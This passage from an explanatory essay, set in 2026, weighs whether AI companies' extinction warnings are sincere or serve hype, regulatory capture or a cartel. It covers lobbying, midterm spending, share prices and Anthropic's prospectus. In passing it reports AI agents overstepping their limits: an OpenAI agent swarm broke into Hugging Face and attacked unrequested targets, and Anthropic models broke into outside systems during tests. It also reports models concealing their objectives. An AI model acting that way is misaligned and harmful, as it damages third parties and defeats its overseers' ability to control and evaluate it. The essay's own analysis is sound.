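Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes the question alongside Sacks's renewed charge of regulatory capture, but the two arguments conflict. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them, the executives are arguing against their own interests, which is a reason to believe them.

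Sacks added another motive, fear of liability. He told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they would face enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a truly harmful cyberattack. The companies may well fear such claims, but that undermines the idea that the danger is imaginary, since they would have no reason to worry unless their products could do the damage. Sacks also said that any company frightened by its unreleased models was free to slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei had already argued in his essay that one company slowing down alone would not be enough.

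### Conservative suspicion

Not all conservatives sided with Trump. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published a commentary whose writer called Coxon's resignation "an op" but also thought the government should take the danger seriously. The writer suspected that Anthropic was using fear to gain control of the regulators because OpenAI's newest model had overtaken its own.

Some of the evidence in the commentary is relevant. Coxon had been at Anthropic for five months at most, which many reports mentioned late or not at all. Nobody outside knew how much stock he held in OpenAI. Other evidence is much weaker. Officers of three campaigning groups, whose funders include an investor in Anthropic, shared Coxon's post within about 15 minutes, but people who campaign about AI risk could be expected to share such news quickly even if nobody had organised it. Coxon told Fox News that he had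 not coordinated his resignation with any third party.

The commentary also compares Anthropic to a restaurant chain that advertises a burrito by describing what it will do to the customer's intestines. The writer admits that this looks like self-sabotage, especially just before a share sale, but explains it as a plan to have the government ban competitors. This explanation would be hard to refute, because if Anthropic's staff had stayed silent, that too could have been read as self-interest, in this case protecting the share price.

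The writer's conclusion is more moderate than the accusation. The writer wants some controls on AI, but not ones that Democrats would run, and complains that the debate is between people like Sanders "who want total control" and conservatives "who want to do nothing". Fear of political control over what AI models say is a large part of the argument. According to a count in the commentary, 22 governors and members of Congress answered Coxon's post with calls for regulation. Only three were Republicans: Cruz, Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran.

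### Scepticism that does not depend on motive

Many politicians would oppose a slowdown even if they believed that AI executives' warnings were sincere. Trump's main reason is China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. A slowdown that binds only American companies could give China the lead. But this argument depends on how large the risk is. If advanced AI could escape anyone's control, building it first would bring little benefit. Amodei and Khanna both want an agreement with China for this reason, though Trump's supporters can reasonably doubt that China would keep one.

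Economic growth is a separate reason to oppose restrictions on AI. Vance said in Paris that the future of AI would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. Someone who expects AI to make the country much richer should demand good evidence before delaying it, whoever is asking for the delay. Some opponents also dislike regulation in general. R Street would probably have objected to compulsory licences for AI models even if university professors had proposed them.

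Other sceptics doubt the science. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) noted that policymakers tended to find such fears overblown and speculative, and largely agreed with them about priorities. It argued that progress had slowed, that human-level AI was far off, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. AI progress has since made this argument outdated. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. The Brookings article had conceded that building systems with general intelligence would be extremely risky before anyone had solved the problem of controlling them, so its reasoning now supports more concern than it did in 2025.

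Brookings disclosed that Meta was one of its donors. A politician who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should be equally sceptical of reassurance from Brookings. The Brookings forecast did turn out to be wrong, but for reasons unrelated to Meta.

The writer in The Daily Wire also had doubts about the science. The writer said nobody had explained how AI would get from hacking a website to killing everybody. The writer also pointed out that Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, and there are now more radiologists than before. Hinton's mistake is a good reason to distrust his timetables, but it has less bearing on whether people could control a machine much more capable than they are.

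### What national security officials think

People who advise on national security can both worry about losing control of AI and be suspicious of AI companies. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 such people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Eighty-seven per cent had worked in the federal government, typically for about ten years. Only about 20 had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is a better guide to the views of officials than to those of legislators.

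The table gives their main answers about risk. Some of these questions had fewer than 111 respondents.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; half of respondents between 15% and 75% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years | Most said less than 1% |
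| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed |

These officials are much more worried about loss of control than about extinction. Their answers on extinction are closer to the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 exercise than to AI researchers' answers, though the questions differed.

In their written answers, some respondents raised the question of whether the companies' warnings are marketing, which the survey had not asked. One predicted that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of human-level and superhuman AI "to create hype for investment". Another thought officials were badly placed to tell promotion from technical fact. Several feared a kind of capture that has little to do with licences. They worried that the government employs too few people who understand AI, so it has to rely on the companies' own claims, which lets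 the companies shape policy for profit. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive made this one of the main points of its report on the survey.

Sacks and these respondents both speak of regulatory capture but want different responses to it. Sacks wants the government to ignore the companies' requests for rules, while the respondents want the government to be able to test AI systems itself, so that it does not have to rely on the companies' claims about how powerful or safe a model is. Testing would help whether the companies were exaggerating the danger or hiding it.

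The sample is not representative. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already considered AI important were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, supported the survey and was a partner in it.

Some claims about the results also go too far. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the study's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33 per cent, so most thought it unlikely. The foreword says a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to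 both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

### Whether the charge changed any decision

The public record contains no clear case of a politician who favoured a rule, became convinced that it was a ploy and then dropped it. Such a case would help show that the accusation of self-interest changed a decision. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, weeks before Vance spoke in Paris and nine months before Sacks accused Anthropic. The Republicans' 2024 platform had already promised to repeal that order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

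State laws are the most likely exception, because Sacks complained about them in October 2025 and Trump signed an order that December directing his officials to challenge them. But Republicans in Congress had already tried to block state AI laws earlier that year, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the plan. Sacks may have made the administration more eager to act or given it an argument, but Republicans had that aim before his quarrel with Clark.

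The administration sometimes acted as if the danger were real. In June 2026, it banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States had no law on AI safety. The ban concerned hacking, not extinction, and hostility to Anthropic may have played a part. But an official who really thought the company exaggerated its products' power would have had little reason to ban them. In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

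On the other side, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI the week before Coxon resigned. Coxon gave Sanders a better argument for a policy he already supported. Cruz had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China to advanced AI, but after the warnings he said that guardrails were necessary. This was only a change of tone, and by mid-September congressional leaders still had no firm plan for a law.

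Officials moved faster when they had an incident to investigate, and they didn't need to decide whether Altman was sincere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

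## What the companies did, and how investors responded

Most large AI companies have opposed binding safety laws or tried to soften them, including laws that spared their smaller competitors. The capture explanation predicts roughly the opposite, that the leaders would ask for costly rules and start-ups would object. Anthropic fits this prediction best because it has supported several such laws, though they bind Anthropic too.

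The table gives the positions of four companies and of Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The last row describes their general approach to national rules, not their view of any particular bill.

| Rule | Who bears most of the burden | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Large developers, with some duties for everyone | Lobbied to soften it, later signed its code of practice | Signed the code | Signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code | Critical |
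| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Large developers | Opposed | Mild support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers | Did not endorse it, welcomed it once signed | Endorsed | Left opposition to trade groups | Welcomed it once signed | Critical |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | Left opposition to trade groups | Left opposition to trade groups | Opposed |
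| Federal bills (late 2026) | Large developers at first | Its president funds a campaign for light rules | Wants a strict national minimum | Prefers national to state rules | Prefers national to state rules | Wants light national rules that override the states |

### Who would pay for the rules

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a scale that only well-funded developers can afford. Its rules on risky uses, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to firms of any size. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as "high risk". Altman was then touring the world calling for regulation. Andreessen Horowitz later invested in Mistral, a French developer that had opposed strict rules for general-purpose models.

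The hardest fight was over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

OpenAI told the bill's sponsor that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Anthropic, which had warned most loudly about catastrophe, asked for changes that helped weaken the bill, including one that limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

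Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, though the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, which very few start-ups could afford. Its better argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta might stop releasing its models, which many start-ups build on, if it feared being sued over what strangers did with them.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Little of the message concerned start-ups, and his complaint that the bill left out smaller models is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was designed to crush small developers.

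A year later, he signed SB 53, a milder law. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

These revenue limits are hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge that Anthropic promotes state laws that damage start-ups. Anthropic could still gain from the laws, because it already published its safety procedures and would have little more to do to comply, while a rival of similar size that had published less would have more to do. This would give Anthropic an advantage over Meta or Musk's xAI, but regulation does not threaten the survival of either company.

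Three major federal proposals were before Congress by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much as Altman had suggested in 2023. Stigler's argument that regulation can protect established companies from competition is most relevant to this bill. The companies already at the frontier would bear the cost first, but a start-up that caught up with them would need the same approval without their lawyers and testing staff.

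Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz take opposite positions on state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei argues a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If he only wanted to exclude competitors, a single national licence would be simpler to lobby for and comply with.

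### How companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. They were less worried about the outcome Sacks fears, heavy rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

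Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the prestige of AI companies, and seven mentioned the companies' influence on the media.

The distraction explanation would also have to work through agenda-setting, which nearly every expert brought up. But the interviews record what experts believe companies do. They do not trace any law to a company's influence, and 17 people chosen for their knowledge of the subject may share the same suspicions. The study is more useful as a guide to where to look for that influence, and its findings suggest looking beyond public testimony, where companies are most careful about how they appear.

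### Campaign money

AI money funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

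Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has also given millions to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections.

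The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained.

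Both networks then largely avoided contested general-election races, which Sledge calculated in late October had received only 5 per cent of their direct spending. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked the industry. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general-election race, but the effort failed after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

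OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with any simple account of the warnings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for licensing in 2023 and supported a slowdown in 2026, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped to pay for a campaign against strict rules. Brockman gave the money as a private citizen, and the two men may disagree. Still, anyone who saw Altman's testimony as an attempt at regulatory capture should have expected OpenAI's leaders to fund the side that wanted more regulation.

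Anthropic's spending matches its words better, but this does little to show whether the company is sincere or seeking regulatory capture. A company that wanted rules for selfish reasons would also fund candidates who promised them. The details of the rules are better evidence, and so far the rules burden Anthropic and spare start-ups.

### Two models held back

AI companies have sometimes cited danger as a reason not to sell or release a product. Critics tend to see this as the clearest case of hype, because a product said to be too dangerous to release sounds more impressive than one anyone can buy.

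The first famous case was GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking headlines, and the announcement did attract heavy press coverage. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

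OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise in February 2019, although the timing fits the marketing explanation. Secrecy also gave it little protection from competitors, since two young researchers from Brown University had built and released a copy by August. The harms OpenAI named were modest and far short of extinction, and the gradual release is roughly what a cautious laboratory would do if it did not know how people would behave. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of that model, which is a reason to doubt its judgement but only weak evidence of dishonesty.

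In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It also restricted access to later Mythos models.

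Altman himself suggested that the motive was marketing, comparing Anthropic on a podcast that month to someone who announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. Sceptics added that Anthropic was short of computing power and might have been unable to serve the model to everyone. The arrangement also introduced the company's best product to some of the richest customers in the world.

But outsiders could test whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. A security company objected that small, freely available models could spot some of the same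 flaws when shown the relevant code, though finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the job.

Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype therefore does not fit Mythos, which was not a weak product described in frightening terms. The evidence about motive is less decisive. Anthropic temporarily gave up sales to the general public but gained publicity and grateful corporate partners, and nobody outside the company can say whether those gains were worth more than the lost sales. Serazio's version of the hype explanation allows for both motives.

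Serazio's own research on advertising gives a different impression. He studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In consumer advertising, companies evidently prefer to show AI doing ordinary tasks, such as organising a book club. If fear sells AI, it must do so mainly to investors and large corporate customers.

### Amodei's first essay

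In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

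He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study how models go wrong.

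His remark that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage" could be self-interested, since the leading company would keep its lead if every company slowed equally. But a sincere executive would have to say something similar, because no company is likely to accept a plan that ruins it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees who wanted a slowdown asked for the American government's help and made a similar point, writing that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

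### What the delays cost

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement and powers to slow frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. He still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

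He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It had paused some launches as well.

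Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put no price on it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the account of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose the next model would raise sales by a tenth. Launching it six weeks late would then cost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion in revenue:

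$16.8 billion × (6 ÷ 13 weeks) × 0.1 ≈ $0.8 billion

The figure of a tenth is invented. The true cost could be much larger if customers left for a competitor, or it could be close to zero. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence on that scale.

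The delay does very little for safety. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The median result was that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can use what the researchers learn in that time.

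The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. He also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which gives him some reason to find the announced one inadequate.

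Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk, was scathing about Amodei's plan. He had earlier compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrected the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

Lifland's estimate shows that the delay does little to protect anyone. Still, giving up six weeks in a close race is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, provided that it really was a delay. It is poor evidence that they will stop when they have to give up ten times as much. Amodei revealed the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and it would have been braver to announce it before the sale.

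### The antitrust suit

An agreement among companies to slow development could violate American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

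The subscribers need to show that there was an agreement. Several executives said similar things in public over one weekend, which might be evidence of a secret deal or might only mean that they had read the same essay. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, which suggests that he thought a private deal would be risky. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

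The suit puts forward a motive that the hype, capture and distraction explanations leave out. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars competing with one another might all be richer if they could agree to stop, just as two shops on the same street might both profit from closing on Sundays. On this view, fear of extinction would be a pretext for a cartel. That would explain why executives want everyone to slow down together but refuse to do it alone. Real danger would explain this equally well, because one careful company cannot prevent a disaster that a careless one causes.

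### Share prices in September

If the hype explanation is right, investors should value AI companies more highly after a frightening warning. The obvious test is how the stock market moved on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

Most AI shares fell. In Asia, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10 per cent, and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix lost more than 6 per cent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). The Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, was down 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

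The American companies did not all move together. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded these changes during the morning:

| Company | What it mainly does in AI | Change on the morning of 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Make chips | Down 5 to 6% |
| Nvidia | Makes chips | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Builds and rents out data centres | Down about 1.6% |
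| Meta | Builds data centres and models | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Builds and rents out data centres | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Builds data centres and models | Up almost 2% |

The analyst Gil Luria explained the pattern to Roytburg. If AI development slows, the big technology companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while the firms that sell them chips lose orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would help Meta and others to catch up. Both explained investors' reactions by which companies would gain or lose from a slowdown, and neither suggested that investors took the warning that AI might kill everyone as a sign of a valuable product.

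The gains at Alphabet and Microsoft give some support to the cartel theory, since they suggest that a shared slowdown might be profitable. But the evidence is weak, because other factors could have pushed shares down. Fighting in the Middle East had raised the price of oil above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government debt had reached 5 per cent, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates that week. Luria himself doubted that the companies would slow down.

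Economists try to remove such influences with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market as a whole, then subtract that from what it actually did:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

This would account for some of the effect of oil prices and interest rates, unless chip makers were especially sensitive to them. A larger difficulty is that Amodei both warned of danger and asked for less AI development, so a fall in Nvidia's shares may reflect only the request. The extinction warnings from Coxon and Hubinger had come out the previous Tuesday, so a careful study would look at that day separately. Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately owned, so neither had a daily share price.

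### The prospectus

Six weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which had to tell potential investors about the risks of buying its shares. Mills (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe these risks, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. One of the risks listed was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

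Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It said models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) points out a more practical worry, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

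Companies have a legal reason to list risks in a prospectus. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the company left out an important risk, but nobody sues over a list that is too long. Anthropic could hardly omit the subject when its chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent. Its lawyers would have wanted the warning included whether or not the founders believed it, so it is not necessarily a confession or a boast.

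Readers disagree about the tone of Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills calls its risk disclosures the wildest in the history of flotations, whereas Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and tried to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the filing is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but tame compared with what Hubinger wrote in September. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

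Anthropic toned down its warnings when it addressed investors directly. This is evidence against the hype explanation, which holds that the warnings are meant to impress investors. In the spring, Axios had suggested instead that talk of danger helps with fundraising because it implies that only a few companies can build AI safely. That may still be true of speeches and interviews, which lawyers don't check sentence by sentence.

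Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had told investors its plan depended on using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. This cast some doubt on the company's sincerity, because Amodei had written in September that the same process could outrun human control and should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". The prospectus also made most of the slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining in, though Anthropic delayed its own training run a few weeks later.

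Buyers at least knew that profit was not Anthropic's only legal purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. These arrangements would make it hard for shareholders to overrule a delay they disliked.

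### Why the flotation proves little

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. That valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, up from $380 billion in February. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December Fortune reported that they were about 45 per cent above that price.

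Anthropic warned about the dangers of AI more than its competitors did, and then carried out the largest flotation on record. This is consistent with the claim that fear sells AI, but nobody can observe how much the company would have raised if its staff had said nothing about extinction. It might have raised less, or it might have raised more from investors who were afraid of regulation and lawsuits. Anthropic's revenue had also grown by 45 per cent in three months, which is enough to attract investors on its own.

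The first-day rise is even weaker evidence. The banks set the $83 price after everyone had heard the warnings, so it presumably already reflected what investors thought of them. Banks also tend to price new shares low. According to the economist Jay Ritter, American flotations since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day, so Anthropic's 17 per cent rise was ordinary.

Companies that reassure the public have prospered too. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave oven. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't by itself show that warnings raise a company's value. Investors more probably wanted to own anything connected with AI.

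A useful test would need many warnings from many companies, each company's share price before and after, and a separate count of the warnings that came with no news about products, laws or slowdowns. Now that Anthropic has a daily share price, somebody could start collecting the data. An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could show professional investors identical financial accounts for an invented AI company, add a chief executive's warning of extinction to a random half of the copies, and ask the investors what they would pay for a share.

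## Who has paid for AI safety research

Private donors paid for most AI safety research until the late 2010s, when the companies that build AI began to hire more safety researchers. Governments began funding the research in 2023. The field therefore had institutes and staff long before any company could have used it to promote a chatbot. Today it is much less independent of the companies, which employ many of its researchers and control access to the models that the rest want to study. Some of its largest donors have also owned shares in Anthropic.

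### Donors before companies

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 with money from Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. He founded it with Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first aim was to build superhuman AI quickly. Yudkowsky soon decided that such AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute more than $1 million over the following years.

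Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing. The institute studied pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Oxford closed it in April 2024, after years of friction with the philosophy faculty.

Some people who worried about AI were also early investors in it. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through a Singularity Institute conference, and his fund became one of the company's first large investors. Elon Musk also bought shares, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to safety groups.

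In January 2015, Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 teams applied, and that July the institute awarded around $7 million to 37 of them, mostly at universities. Part of the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main donor. It gave $5.6 million in 2016 to start a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, and $55 million in 2019 to start a Georgetown University centre on technology and national security. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's finances, estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly an eighth of its total grant spending.

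Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to OpenAI. In 2017, it promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025.

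Nobody hid these ties, and in 2017 only a few dozen people worked on AI safety, so a donor who knew the subject was bound to know the researchers. But the grant is a poor example of independent money. The donor wanted to make AI safer, yet gave nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received as a non-profit and so helped build one of the companies whose products AI safety researchers now worry about.

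### Safety teams inside the companies

DeepMind had a small technical safety team by 2016, and OpenAI's consisted of two people in 2017. Anthropic was founded in 2021 partly to do safety research. A company team can study models before anyone else sees them and can use far more computing power than a university could afford. The company can also stop the work or keep the results private.

The first joint body was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016. It brought companies together with universities and campaigners to agree on good practice, mostly on present-day issues such as fairness and the effect on jobs. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, complaining that it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved.

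OpenAI made the largest promise. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured "to date". It also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, with help from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

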